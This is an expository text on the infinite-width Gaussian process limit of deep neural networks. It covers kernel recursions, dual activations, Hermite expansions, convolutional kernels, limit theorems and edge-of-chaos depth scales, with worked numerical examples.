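Cho and Saul's stacked kernels had the right formula for a deep network but the wrong justification. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that the feature map of an infinitely wide layer outputs infinitely many numbers, so we cannot apply a map that takes only $d$ numbers to its output. The arc-cosine formula still works, because it uses only lengths and inner products, which infinite lists of numbers can also have. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups proved that the kernel of a finite network with several random layers converges to Cho and Saul's stacked kernel as the layers widen.

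### The recursion

The derivation tracks the empirical conjugate kernel of each layer $l$ in turn, which is a table of inner products $\hat C^{l}(x,x')$, one for each pair of inputs. The input counts as layer 0, so $\hat C^0(x,x') = x\cdot x'/d$, which involves no random weights.

Hold the activations of layer $l-1$ fixed and draw only the weights and biases of layer $l$. The quantity $z_i^l(x)$ that enters neuron $i$ then behaves like the output of a frozen network with a random readout. Its values are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariance is

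$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[z_i^l(x),z_i^l(x')\big] = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\hat C^{l-1}(x,x').$$

As Lee and colleagues note, this is exact at any width if the weights are Gaussian. Different neurons in layer $l$ have separate weights, so they are independent once the layer below is fixed. The layer below affects their distribution only through its table of inner products, $\hat C^{l-1}$.

The new table $\hat C^l$ is an average of $N$ products $\phi(z_j^l(x))\,\phi(z_j^l(x'))$. Given the layer below, these products are independent and have the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, their average approaches its expected value as $N$ grows, and its variance shrinks like $1/N$. The expected value is

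$$F(c,q,q') = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big],$$

where $u$ and $v$ stand for what enters the neuron at $x$ and at $x'$. They are Gaussian with mean zero, variances $q$ and $q'$, and covariance $c$. The function $F$ needs only these three numbers because the product involves the neuron at only two inputs.

Now apply this from the bottom of the network upwards. The table $\hat C^0$ is fixed, so $\hat C^1$ converges to a fixed function as the first layer widens. The second layer then receives a table that hardly varies from one random draw to the next. Since $F$ is continuous for the usual activations, a small error in one table causes only a small error in the next, and the errors vanish for any fixed number of layers. This leaves a recursion with no randomness:

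$$K^1(x,x') = \sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d},$$

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,F(c,q,q').$$

Here $c=K^{l-1}(x,x')$ is the covariance from the layer below, and $q=K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $q'=K^{l-1}(x',x')$ are the variances.

For a network with $L$ hidden layers, the conjugate kernel is $F$ applied to $K^L$, and the NNGP kernel is $K^{L+1}$.

The output becomes Gaussian by the same argument. With the hidden layers fixed, the output is Gaussian with covariance $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\hat C^L$. At finite width this covariance varies between random draws of the hidden layers, so the output's distribution over all draws is a mixture of Gaussians, which is not itself Gaussian. As the width grows, the covariance converges to $K^{L+1}$ and the mixture becomes a single Gaussian. Neurons that share a random layer below depend on each other only through that layer's table, so they become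 independent when the table stops varying.

For ReLU without the factor $\sqrt2$, $F$ is half of Cho and Saul's arc-cosine kernel, with variances in place of squared lengths:

$$F(c,q,q') = \frac{\sqrt{q\,q'}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big), \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{c}{\sqrt{q\,q'}}.$$

When $\sigma_w^2=1.6$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.1$, two orthogonal inputs, each with squared length $d$, both have variance $0.1+1.6=1.7$ in the first layer. Their covariance is 0.1, which comes entirely from the shared bias, so their correlation is 0.059. In the second layer, the recursion gives variances of 1.46 and a covariance of 0.574, so the correlation rises to 0.393. We compute the kernel for a whole data set by repeating this calculation for each pair of inputs, so the similarity of two inputs does not depend on the rest of the data set.

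### The dual activation

The recursion simplifies if every variance equals 1. The three arguments of $F$ then reduce to one, the correlation $\rho$:

$$\hat\phi(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X)\,\phi(Y)\big],$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$. In 2016 Daniely, Frostig and Singer, in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, named $\hat\phi$ the dual activation of $\phi$. A year later Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, called the same function the conjugate activation and wrote of the network's "conjugate kernel space", crediting the kernel itself to the 2016 paper.

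An activation is normalised if $\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)^2]=1$. Then $\hat\phi(1)=1$, and with $\sigma_w^2=1$ and no bias, every variance stays at 1 from layer to layer. The conjugate kernel of a deep network is then the dual activation applied once for each hidden layer:

$$C(x,x') = \hat\phi\big(\hat\phi(\cdots\hat\phi(\rho_0)\cdots)\big),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the correlation of the two inputs, the cosine of the angle between them. A bias of variance $\beta$, balanced by a weight variance of $1-\beta$, replaces the argument $\rho$ at each layer by $(1-\beta)\rho+\beta$, which moves it closer to 1.

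The table gives the duals of some normalised activations.

| Activation | $\phi(x)$ | Dual $\hat\phi(\rho)$ | First terms in powers of $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $x$ | $\rho$ | $\rho$ |
| Step | $\sqrt2$ if $x\ge0$, otherwise 0 | $1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$ | $\frac12+\frac{\rho}{\pi}+\frac{\rho^3}{6\pi}+\cdots$ |
| ReLU | $\sqrt2\max(0,x)$ | $\frac{1}{\pi}\big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho)\rho\big)$ | $\frac1\pi+\frac\rho2+\frac{\rho^2}{2\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{24\pi}+\cdots$ |
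| Exponential | $e^{x-1}$ | $e^{\rho-1}$ | $\frac1e+\frac{\rho}{e}+\frac{\rho^2}{2e}+\cdots$ |

Daniely and colleagues mistakenly print the exponential activation as $e^{x-2}$. Only $e^{x-1}$ is normalised and has the dual they give, $e^{\rho-1}$. For inputs of length 1, this dual equals $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2)$, the Gaussian kernel that Williams obtained from bump-shaped neurons and Rahimi and Recht from cosine features.

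The formula in the ReLU row is enough to compute the correlation between two inputs at each layer of a deep network. For two orthogonal inputs, with scaled ReLU neurons and no bias, the correlation after one hidden layer is $\hat\phi(0)=1/\pi\approx0.318$. The second layer applies the same formula to 0.318. The square root is 0.948, and the other term is $0.318\,(\pi-\arccos(0.318))=0.318\times1.895=0.603$. Their sum is 1.551, and dividing by $\pi$ gives a correlation of 0.494. Applying the formula twice more gives the correlations after the third and fourth layers.

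| Hidden layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 | 0.681 |
| Angle | 90° | 71.4° | 60.4° | 52.8° | 47.1° |

Each layer brings the inputs closer together. Two opposite inputs have correlation 0 after the first layer, so they then go through the same sequence as inputs that start with correlation 0, one layer later.

### Why every layer gives a valid kernel

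Kernel regression requires a positive semidefinite kernel. $C(x,x')$ meets this condition because it is an average of products $\phi(z(x))\,\phi(z(x'))$. An expansion in Hermite polynomials gives a second proof and also shows which kernels a network can have.

The normalised Hermite polynomials begin with $h_0(x)=1$, $h_1(x)=x$ and $h_2(x)=(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$. (An $h$ with a numerical subscript and a scalar argument is a polynomial, not a neuron's activation.) For a standard Gaussian $X$, the expected value of $h_m(X)h_n(X)$ is 1 if $m=n$ and 0 otherwise. Any activation function $\phi$ with a finite mean square under this Gaussian can be expanded as $\phi=\sum_n a_n h_n$.

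For correlated Gaussians $X$ and $Y$, the key identity is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_m(X)\,h_n(Y)\big] = \begin{cases}\rho^n & \text{if } m=n,\\ 0 & \text{if } m\neq n.\end{cases}$$

The proof starts from the series $e^{tX-t^2/2}=\sum_n \frac{t^n}{\sqrt{n!}}\,h_n(X)$. We multiply it by the corresponding series in $s$ and $Y$ and take the expectation. Since $tX+sY$ is Gaussian with variance $t^2+s^2+2st\rho$, the result is $e^{st\rho}=\sum_n \frac{(st)^n}{n!}\rho^n$. This contains only equal powers of $s$ and $t$, and comparing coefficients gives the identity.

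If we insert the expansion of $\phi$ into the definition of the dual, all the cross terms vanish:

$$\hat\phi(\rho)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}a_n^2\,\rho^n.$$

Every coefficient is a square, so none is negative, and this makes each layer's kernel valid. If $\rho(x,x')$ is an inner product of features, then $\rho^2$ is the inner product of their pairwise products, $\rho^3$ is the inner product of their triple products, and so on. A sum of kernels with non-negative weights is also a kernel. The cosine of the angle between two inputs is a kernel, so the first layer's output is too, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

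The argument also covers inputs with different variances. For an input with variance $q$, we expand $\phi(\sqrt q\,X)$ instead, so the coefficients $a_n(q)$ depend on $q$. The kernel's terms become $a_n(q)\,a_n(q')\,\rho^n$, which only rescales each input's features. For a single layer with a bias, *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) also uses the Hermite expansion to write the features as products of the input's coordinates and one extra coordinate for the bias.

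Because its coefficients are squares, the dual is non-decreasing and convex between 0 and 1, and *Beyond ReLU* (2025) shows that it is strictly increasing there unless the activation is constant. Its value at zero is $a_0^2$, the square of the activation's mean. An activation with mean zero, such as the identity or tanh, therefore keeps orthogonal inputs orthogonal, while ReLU gives them a positive correlation.

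The expansion also makes it easy to derive new duals from known ones. Since the derivative of $h_n$ is $\sqrt n\,h_{n-1}$, the dual of $\phi'$ is the derivative of $\hat\phi$. The derivative of the scaled ReLU is the scaled step function, so integrating the step's dual from 0 and adding the constant $1/\pi$ gives the ReLU's dual without a second integral over the weights.

For ReLU, the coefficients of degree 0, 1 and 2 add up to 0.977 out of 1, and those up to degree 4 add up to 0.991. The kernel of one ReLU layer is therefore close to a quadratic polynomial in the inner product of the inputs. Conversely, *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) starts from the kernel $(x\cdot x')^n$ on inputs of length 1 and uses random neurons with a Hermite polynomial activation as its features.

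Squaring the coefficients discards their signs, so different activations can have the same kernel. For example, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(-x)$ have the same dual. Daniely and colleagues show that every power series whose coefficients are non-negative and have a finite sum is the dual of some activation, because we can choose $a_n$ to be the square root of the $n$-th coefficient.

One hidden layer can therefore replace two. The composition of two duals is again a power series with non-negative coefficients, so it is the dual of another activation. For two ReLU layers, the first two coefficients of the composition are 0.494 and 0.302, compared with 0.318 and 0.5 for one layer. Repeating this step reduces any number of layers to one. For inputs of equal length, a deep fully connected network thus has the same conjugate kernel as a network with one hidden layer and an unusual activation, though depth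 can still be a convenient way to get a good kernel.

### Activations without a closed form

For tanh and many other activations, the expectation in $F$ has no simple formula. Evaluating it numerically on a grid for every pair of inputs is slow. For 50,000 training images there are 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a $501 \times 501$ grid requires about 250,000 evaluations per pair in every layer.

Lee and colleagues avoided this by computing a lookup table once:

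1. Rescale all inputs to the same length. The variance $K^l(x,x)$ is then the same for every input in each layer, so $F$ depends only on this variance and the correlation.
2. Choose 501 variances from 0 to 100 and 500 correlations between −1 and 1. For each combination, approximate the expectation by a weighted sum of $\phi(u)\phi(v)$ over the grid of values for $u$ and $v$, with weights proportional to the Gaussian density.
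3. For each pair of inputs, look up the four nearest entries, interpolate between them, multiply by $\sigma_w^2$ and add $\sigma_b^2$.
4. Repeat the third step for each layer.

The table has 250,500 entries, about one ten-thousandth of the number of pairs in a single layer, and each entry takes about as much work as evaluating one pair directly. The table depends only on the activation, so the same one works for every depth and every choice of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. Building it took about seven and a half minutes on six processors. Computing each layer's kernel for 50,000 images of handwritten digits then took 90 to 140 seconds on 64 processors, less than the 180 to 220 seconds needed to solve the regression equations. For ReLU, where the exact kernel is available, the numerical kernel agreed closely with it. The drawback is that the rescaling in the first step discards any information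 in the overall size of an input.

### Kernels for other architectures

Daniely and colleagues extended the recursion beyond simple stacks of layers. Their starting point is a computation skeleton, a directed graph without cycles in which each node except the inputs carries an activation function. A skeleton describes a whole family of networks, because replacing each node with $r$ neurons and drawing the weights at random gives a network of width $r$. It also defines a kernel. Each node averages the kernels of the nodes that feed into it and applies its dual activation:

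$$\kappa_v(x,x') = \hat\phi_v\Big(\text{average of } \kappa_u(x,x') \text{ over the nodes } u \text{ that feed into } v\Big).$$

The graph's structure can change which inputs count as similar. Suppose each input consists of two patches, each a vector of length 1. In pair A, the two inputs are identical in the first patch and opposite in the second. In pair B, they are orthogonal in both patches. The average correlation is 0 for both pairs, so a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers gives both the kernel value 0.494.

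In the convolutional version, the first layer processes each patch separately and the second combines the results. For pair A, the patch kernels are $\hat\phi(1)=1$ and $\hat\phi(-1)=0$, which average to 0.5, and the second layer turns this into 0.609. For pair B, both patch kernels are 0.318 and the final value is 0.494. The convolutional kernel reflects pair A's agreement on one patch, which the fully connected kernel cannot do.

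Daniely and colleagues make a more general comparison, for inputs that are lists of $n$ numbers, each 1 or −1. They measure a function's complexity by its norm, the size of the smallest readout weights that produce it from the kernel's features. In a fully connected kernel, a function with norm at most $n$ matches a polynomial of degree two up to an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. In a convolutional kernel, the average of any bounded functions that each depend on a few neighbouring numbers has a norm of only about $\sqrt n$, however irregular these functions are. This advantage comes from the pattern of connections, so it remains when the layers are collapsed.

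They also proved that the empirical kernel of a random network converges to the skeleton's kernel as $r$ grows. Their proof covers ReLU and smooth activations with bounded values and derivatives, for inputs made up of unit vectors. All the layers widen together.

### The limit theorems

The theorem of Daniely and colleagues covers the network's kernel but not the distribution of its outputs. If the weights are Gaussian, however, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian once the hidden layers are fixed, so convergence of the kernel implies that the outputs are also jointly Gaussian in the limit. The work that explicitly established the Gaussian process limit took a different approach.

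In their main derivation, Lee and colleagues let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one at a time, starting with the first. Each layer then receives inputs that are already a Gaussian process, so the central limit theorem applies directly. Matthews and colleagues trace this step to a 2015 paper by Hazan and Jaakkola and explain why it is not sufficient. In a real network all the widths are finite, so the inputs to the second layer are never exactly Gaussian, and how quickly they approach a Gaussian could affect the layers above.

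The order in which quantities go to infinity can change the result. For example, the ratio $a/(a+b)$ tends to 1 if $a$ goes to infinity first, tends to 0 if $b$ does, and stays at one half if the two grow while remaining equal. Lee and colleagues also give a second derivation, similar to the one above, which they describe as independent of the order of the limits. But it still replaces the random tables by their expected values one layer at a time, without showing that the errors stay small when all the layers grow at once.

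Matthews and colleagues proved the case where they do. Their theorem covers a fully connected network with any fixed number of hidden layers and Gaussian weights. The widths may grow at very different rates, as long as they all increase without limit. The activation must be continuous and satisfy

$$|\phi(u)| \le c + m|u|$$

for some constants $c$ and $m$, which holds for ReLU, tanh and most activations in common use. An earlier version of their proof, which appeared at the same conference as the paper by Lee and colleagues, worked only for ReLU and for particular growth rates.

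Matthews and colleagues do not fix the layer below in their proof, so the terms that add up to a neuron's input are not independent. They are exchangeable, however, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Matthews and colleagues therefore apply a 1958 central limit theorem for exchangeable variables and check its conditions layer by layer. Their result covers any countable set of inputs, which is enough for regression, but not properties such as continuity, which involve a continuum of inputs.

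They also checked the prediction by simulation, comparing the outputs of 2,000 random ReLU networks at ten input points with 2,000 samples from the limiting Gaussian process. They measured the distance between the two sets of samples by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between the two sets' averages of any suitably smooth function. At every depth they tested, the distance fell as the networks widened, whether the hidden layers had equal widths, grew towards the output or shrank towards it. At a given width, deeper networks were further from the limit.

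Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, fixed the layer below and tracked the table of inner products, as in the derivation above. This let them weaken the condition on the activation so that its derivative may grow as fast as an exponential. Their theorem therefore covers the exponential activation, which the linear bound excludes. Neither theorem covers step functions, because they are discontinuous. The argument with fixed layers still works for step functions, because their outputs are bounded and their $F$ is continuous as long as the variances are positive.

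Their main subject was convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. A channel is the set of outputs of one filter, and the number of channels takes the place of width. The kernel now has to compare two inputs at two positions, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$. The first half of the update averages over the filter's window:

$$K_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\sum_{\beta}v_\beta\,C_{\alpha+\beta,\alpha'+\beta}(x,x'),$$

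where $\beta$ runs over the positions in the window and the weights $v_\beta$ add up to 1. The second half applies $F$ as before, to give the next layer's $C$.

When $\alpha=\alpha'$, the right-hand side of this formula contains only terms in which both positions are the same. The recursion for the same-position entries therefore never uses the entries for different positions. If the readout has separate weights for each position, the final kernel also uses only same-position entries. Sharing a filter across the image changes only the entries for different positions, so with this readout a convolutional network has the same kernel as a network that uses different weights at each position. Novak and colleagues proved this and pointed out that sharing weights across positions, often considered the main strength of convolutional networks, makes no difference in this limit.

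The result changes if the network averages over all positions before the readout (global average pooling). The average mixes entries for different positions, so shared weights now matter. The kernel also takes much more computation, because each pair of 32-by-32-pixel images needs $1024^2$, or about a million, entries instead of 1,024. For such cases Novak and colleagues estimate the kernel by drawing many random networks and averaging their empirical kernels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues independently derived one of the same convolutional kernels at about the same time.

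*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) cites two extensions. In 2019 Yang proved a Gaussian limit for almost any architecture built from random matrix multiplications and functions applied to each neuron, including recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step of a sequence. In 2020 Hron and colleagues studied attention, the central operation in language models, and found a case where increasing the width alone does not give a Gaussian limit.

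### Where the Gaussian limit fails

The limit depends on averaging over many neurons in every hidden layer. Suppose that one hidden layer has only ten scaled ReLU neurons and that all the others are infinitely wide. If the inputs to these ten neurons have variance 1, the average of their squared activations has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{5/10}\approx0.71$. With no biases, the wide layers above preserve this average, so it becomes the variance of the output. The output is then a mixture of Gaussians with very different variances. In about one in a thousand draws of the weights, all ten neurons output zero, and so does the network.

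Some researchers introduce narrow layers deliberately. Deep Gaussian processes, for example, feed the output of one Gaussian process into the next through a few variables. Novak and colleagues describe them as potentially richer models that are harder to analyse and need more computation. Matthews and colleagues note that the Gaussian limit may be undesirable, because it implies that the network has no hierarchical representation.

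Very deep networks can also depart from the Gaussian limit, because the theorems assume a fixed number of layers. In a ReLU network like the one above but with $N$ neurons in every hidden layer, each layer multiplies the average squared activation by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/N$. After $L$ layers, the variance of the product is $(1+5/N)^L-1$. With 100 neurons per layer, this is 0.16 after three layers and about 1.65 after twenty. If depth and width grow in proportion, the variance does not go to zero, so the output does not become Gaussian.

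The activation can also cause problems. Matthews and colleagues construct one that turns a Gaussian input into a Cauchy variable, whose square has no finite average, so the kernel does not exist. Neal's heavy-tailed readout weights have a similar effect on the output.

Attention fails for a different reason. An attention head's output at each position in a sequence is a weighted average of vectors from all positions. The weights come from scores, and the score between positions $a$ and $b$ is the inner product of a query vector for $a$ and a key vector for $b$, divided by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the length of these vectors. With random network weights, the score is a sum of $N$ mean-zero products divided by $\sqrt N$, which approaches a Gaussian random variable rather than a fixed number as $N$ grows. The attention weights therefore stay random at infinite width, and all the head's outputs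 share them, so the output is again a mixture of Gaussians. Dividing by $N$ would remove the randomness, but all the scores would then go to zero and the head would weight all positions equally.

Hron and colleagues showed that the Gaussian limit returns if the number of heads also goes to infinity. Each head has its own random queries and keys, so the layer averages over many independent sets of attention weights, just as a fully connected layer averages over its neurons.

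## What depth and activation do to the kernel

The kernel of a deep network comes from applying the same formula once per layer. For most choices of weight and bias variance, the kernel becomes useless after enough layers because every pair of distinct inputs has the same similarity.

### Fixed points of the recursion

Start with a single input. Each layer changes its variance $q$ to

$$\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt q\,Z)^2\big],$$

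where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. A fixed point $q^*$ is a variance that this map leaves unchanged. In 2016, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied these maps for tanh networks. With any bias at all, there is one fixed point, and the variance often reaches it within four layers. Without a bias, the variance shrinks to zero if $\sigma_w^2<1$ and settles at a positive value if $\sigma_w^2>1$.

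Once the variances of two inputs have settled at a positive $q^*$, only their correlation $\rho$ still changes. Each layer replaces it by

$$f(\rho)=\frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big]\Big),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussians with variance $q^*$ and correlation $\rho$. Identical inputs stay identical, so $f(1)=1$. The slope there decides what happens to inputs that are nearly identical. Differentiating a dual activation amounts to replacing $\phi$ by $\phi'$, so the slope is

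$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,Z)^2\big].$$

Like a dual activation, $f$ is convex between 0 and 1, so it lies above its tangent at 1, which has slope $\chi_1$. If $\chi_1\le1$ and the activation is nonlinear, then $f(\rho)>\rho$ for $0\le\rho<1$, and the correlation rises layer by layer to 1. If $\chi_1>1$, then $f(\rho)<\rho$ just below 1. Since $f(0)\ge0$, $f$ must have a fixed point $\rho^*<1$, and convexity allows only one. The correlation between any two distinct inputs then moves towards $\rho^*$ if it starts positive.

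Poole and colleagues call the region with $\chi_1<1$ the ordered phase and the region with $\chi_1>1$ the chaotic phase. The boundary $\chi_1=1$ is the critical line, or edge of chaos.

The formulas for Williams's error-function kernel are simple enough to illustrate all three cases. The weight and bias variances in the table give $q^*=1$, so the correlation map is $f(\rho)=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{2\rho}{3}$. The two inputs start with a correlation of 0.9.

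| | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ | 1.00 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| Bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ | 0.535 | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Slope $\chi_1$ | 0.57 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Correlation after 5 layers | 0.994 | 0.916 | 0.846 |
| After 10 layers | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.783 |
| After 20 layers | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.666 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |

The shared biases pull the two inputs together, and large weights push them into the curved part of the activation, where their difference grows.

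Close to a fixed point, each layer multiplies the remaining gap $\varepsilon$ by the slope $\chi$ of the map at that point. After $l$ layers the gap is

$$\varepsilon_l\approx\varepsilon_0\,\chi^{\,l}=\varepsilon_0\,e^{-l/\xi},\qquad \xi=-\frac{1}{\ln\chi}.$$

The depth scale $\xi$ is the number of layers over which the gap shrinks by a factor of $e$. It is 1.8 layers in the ordered column and 10.5 in the chaotic one, where the relevant slope, at $\rho^*$, is 0.909. With a slope of 0.99, it would be about 100 layers.

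On the critical line the slope is 1 and $\xi$ is infinite, so the next term in the expansion determines how fast $\varepsilon_l$ shrinks. For a smooth activation, $\varepsilon_{l+1}\approx\varepsilon_l-\kappa\varepsilon_l^2$, where $\kappa$ is half the second derivative of $f$ at 1. Each layer therefore adds about $\kappa$ to $1/\varepsilon_l$, so the collapse still happens, but $\varepsilon_l$ falls like $1/(\kappa l)$ instead of exponentially.

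The collapse prevents kernel regression from generalizing in both phases. Deep in the ordered phase, a new input is equally similar to all the training inputs, so the prediction is close to the average target everywhere. Deep in the chaotic phase, each input is equally dissimilar to all the others, so the regression fits the training data but makes the same prediction for every new input.

### Predicting which deep networks will train

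Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that a deep network can be trained only if differences between inputs persist through its layers. They also calculated how gradients change on the way back from the output, under the simplifying assumption that the backward pass uses random weights independent of those in the forward pass. Each layer then multiplies the mean squared gradient by $\chi_1$, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. In random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, the measured gradients matched this prediction over many orders of magnitude.

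Schoenholz and colleagues then trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The weight variance ranged from 1 to 4, and the bias variance was 0.05. Networks were trainable up to a depth of about $6\xi$ for both data sets and for two training algorithms. At that depth the gap between two inputs has shrunk by a factor of $e^6\approx400$. The 6 is empirical, and the researchers did not know why it has this value.

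Vanishing gradients alone could also explain this result, because both depth scales diverge at the same line. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, separates the two explanations. Two copies of the same input with different neurons switched off no longer match, so a correlation of 1 is no longer a fixed point and $\xi$ stays finite everywhere, while the size of the gradients can still be stable. Even with 1 percent of the neurons switched off, the deepest trainable networks had about 100 layers, and $\xi$ predicted the trainable region well.

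*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines "signal propagation", and that two inputs with a correlation near 1 still carry information. The objection is fair, since exact arithmetic preserves even tiny differences. In kernel regression, however, the loss of information has a definite meaning, because the ridge and rounding errors set the smallest difference that matters. In the ordered column of the table, the initial gap of 0.1 becomes too small to resolve in 16-digit double-precision arithmetic after about 60 layers.

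### Why ReLU has a critical point instead of a line

Because ReLU scales with its input, the variance map is a straight line, $q\mapsto\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}q$, and $\chi_1=\sigma_w^2/2$ at every variance. The map has a stable fixed point only if $\sigma_w^2<2$. At $\sigma_w^2=2$ the slope is critical, but any bias adds $\sigma_b^2$ to the variance at every layer, without limit. The slope is therefore critical with bounded variance only at $\sigma_w^2=2$, $\sigma_b^2=0$, where each input keeps its own variance through every layer, as Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau showed in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019).

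ReLU has no chaotic phase. Without a bias, the weight variance cancels out of the correlation, which climbs to 1 at the same speed for every $\sigma_w^2$. The two phases differ in the variance, which stays bounded in one (shrinking to zero if there is no bias) and grows without limit in the other.

To find the speed, expand the ReLU's dual near 1:

$$\hat\phi(1-t)=1-t+a\,t^{3/2}+\cdots,\qquad a=\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\approx0.30.$$

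The gap therefore obeys $t_{l+1}\approx t_l-a\,t_l^{3/2}$. Treating this as the differential equation $dt/dl=-a\,t^{3/2}$ gives $t\approx 4/(a^2l^2)=9\pi^2/(2l^2)$, the rate Hayou and colleagues proved. After 100 layers, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.996, or an angle of roughly 5°, for any two inputs that did not start out parallel. The gap falls like $1/l^2$ because ReLU has a kink, while smooth activations give the slower $1/l$. Hayou and colleagues used this difference to explain why smooth versions of ReLU often work better in very deep networks.

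### The kernel's accuracy along the critical line

This theory was about networks meant to be trained, but Lee and colleagues tested it on the NNGP kernel itself, which involves no gradient descent. They computed the kernel for a grid of weight and bias variances, used it for regression on image labels, and measured the test accuracy. For both tanh and ReLU, accuracy was highest near the critical line and fell to chance far from it. Accuracy fell faster with distance from the line for deeper kernels. Lee and colleagues explain that the data can influence the prediction only through the difference between the kernel and its infinite-depth limit, which eventually becomes too small for the computer to represent as depth increases.

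The variances matter much less for shallow kernels. On 50,000 handwritten digits, the best ReLU kernel had one hidden layer and a weight variance of 0.10, far below 2. The best depth also varied greatly with the amount of data. For CIFAR-10, the best tanh kernel had 50 hidden layers with 1,000 training images and three with 45,000.

The critical line assumes infinite width. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated how it moves in a tanh network of width $N$. Each layer multiplies the distance between two nearby inputs by a random factor, and a product of random factors with mean 1 usually shrinks. If each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, growth in a few networks keeps the mean squared distance constant, but in a typical network the squared distance falls by 1 percent every two layers. To preserve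 the typical distance, the weight variance has to exceed its infinite-width critical value by about $8/N$ at a bias variance of 0.05. At width 64, the predicted shift is 0.12 and the measured shift is 0.14.

The shift made little difference when Caesar trained 96-layer tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST. Networks with weight variance 1 and no bias, the end of the infinite-width critical line, averaged 71.3 percent accuracy. Using a better point on the same line and rescaling the first layer raised this to 89.3 percent. Adding the finite-width correction gave 90.3 percent, a difference within experimental error.

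A larger $q^*$ makes the network more nonlinear, but it also increases $\kappa$, which compresses the differences in similarity between pairs of inputs. Caesar's rule chooses the point with the largest $q^*$ that keeps this compression below a factor of $e$ over the whole depth. This gives $q^* = 0.31$ for 32 layers and $q^* = 0.14$ for 96.

### Which functions are easy for the kernel

The fixed points describe similarities between inputs, not which functions kernel regression can learn. In 2016, Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks in the chaotic phase and found that its curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width. They argued that no shallow network can compute such functions efficiently, which suggested that depth would matter a great deal. But their argument is about how many neurons a network needs, and the conjugate kernel describes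 a network with infinitely many.

The functions that a readout with finite-norm weights can produce from the kernel's features form the kernel's function space, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space. We can describe this space exactly if the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics. On a circle these are sines and cosines. In higher dimensions they are polynomials that oscillate faster as their degree $k$ rises. Averaging the kernel against a harmonic of degree $k$ returns the same harmonic multiplied by an eigenvalue $\mu_k$.

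If a function has coefficients $a_{k,j}$ in terms of these harmonics, where $j$ numbers the harmonics of degree $k$, its squared norm in the function space is

$$\|f\|^2=\sum_{k,j}\frac{a_{k,j}^2}{\mu_k},$$

and the function belongs to the space if this sum is finite. Where $\mu_k$ is small, that part of the function requires large readout weights. With $n$ examples and ridge $\lambda$, regression recovers roughly the fraction $n\mu_k/(n\mu_k+\lambda)$ of it. The rate at which $\mu_k$ falls with $k$, the eigenvalue decay, therefore determines how smooth a function must be for the kernel to learn it easily.

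### Deep ReLU kernels and shallow ones

Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, found that the decay depends on how the kernel behaves for nearly identical and nearly opposite inputs. Suppose that near correlation 1 the kernel is a polynomial in the gap $t$ plus a term $c\,t^\nu$, where $\nu$ is not a whole number, and that it has a similar form near −1. Then, apart from special cases in which the terms at the two ends cancel,

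$$\mu_k\sim C\,k^{-d-2\nu+1}.$$

The same thing happens with Fourier series, whose coefficients decay more slowly when the function has a sharper kink.

For one ReLU layer, the expansion above has $\nu=3/2$, so the eigenvalues fall like $k^{-d-2}$. On the ordinary sphere, with $d=3$, doubling the degree divides the eigenvalue by 32. Now add a second layer by putting the expansion into itself:

$$\hat\phi\big(\hat\phi(1-t)\big)=1-t+2a\,t^{3/2}+\cdots$$

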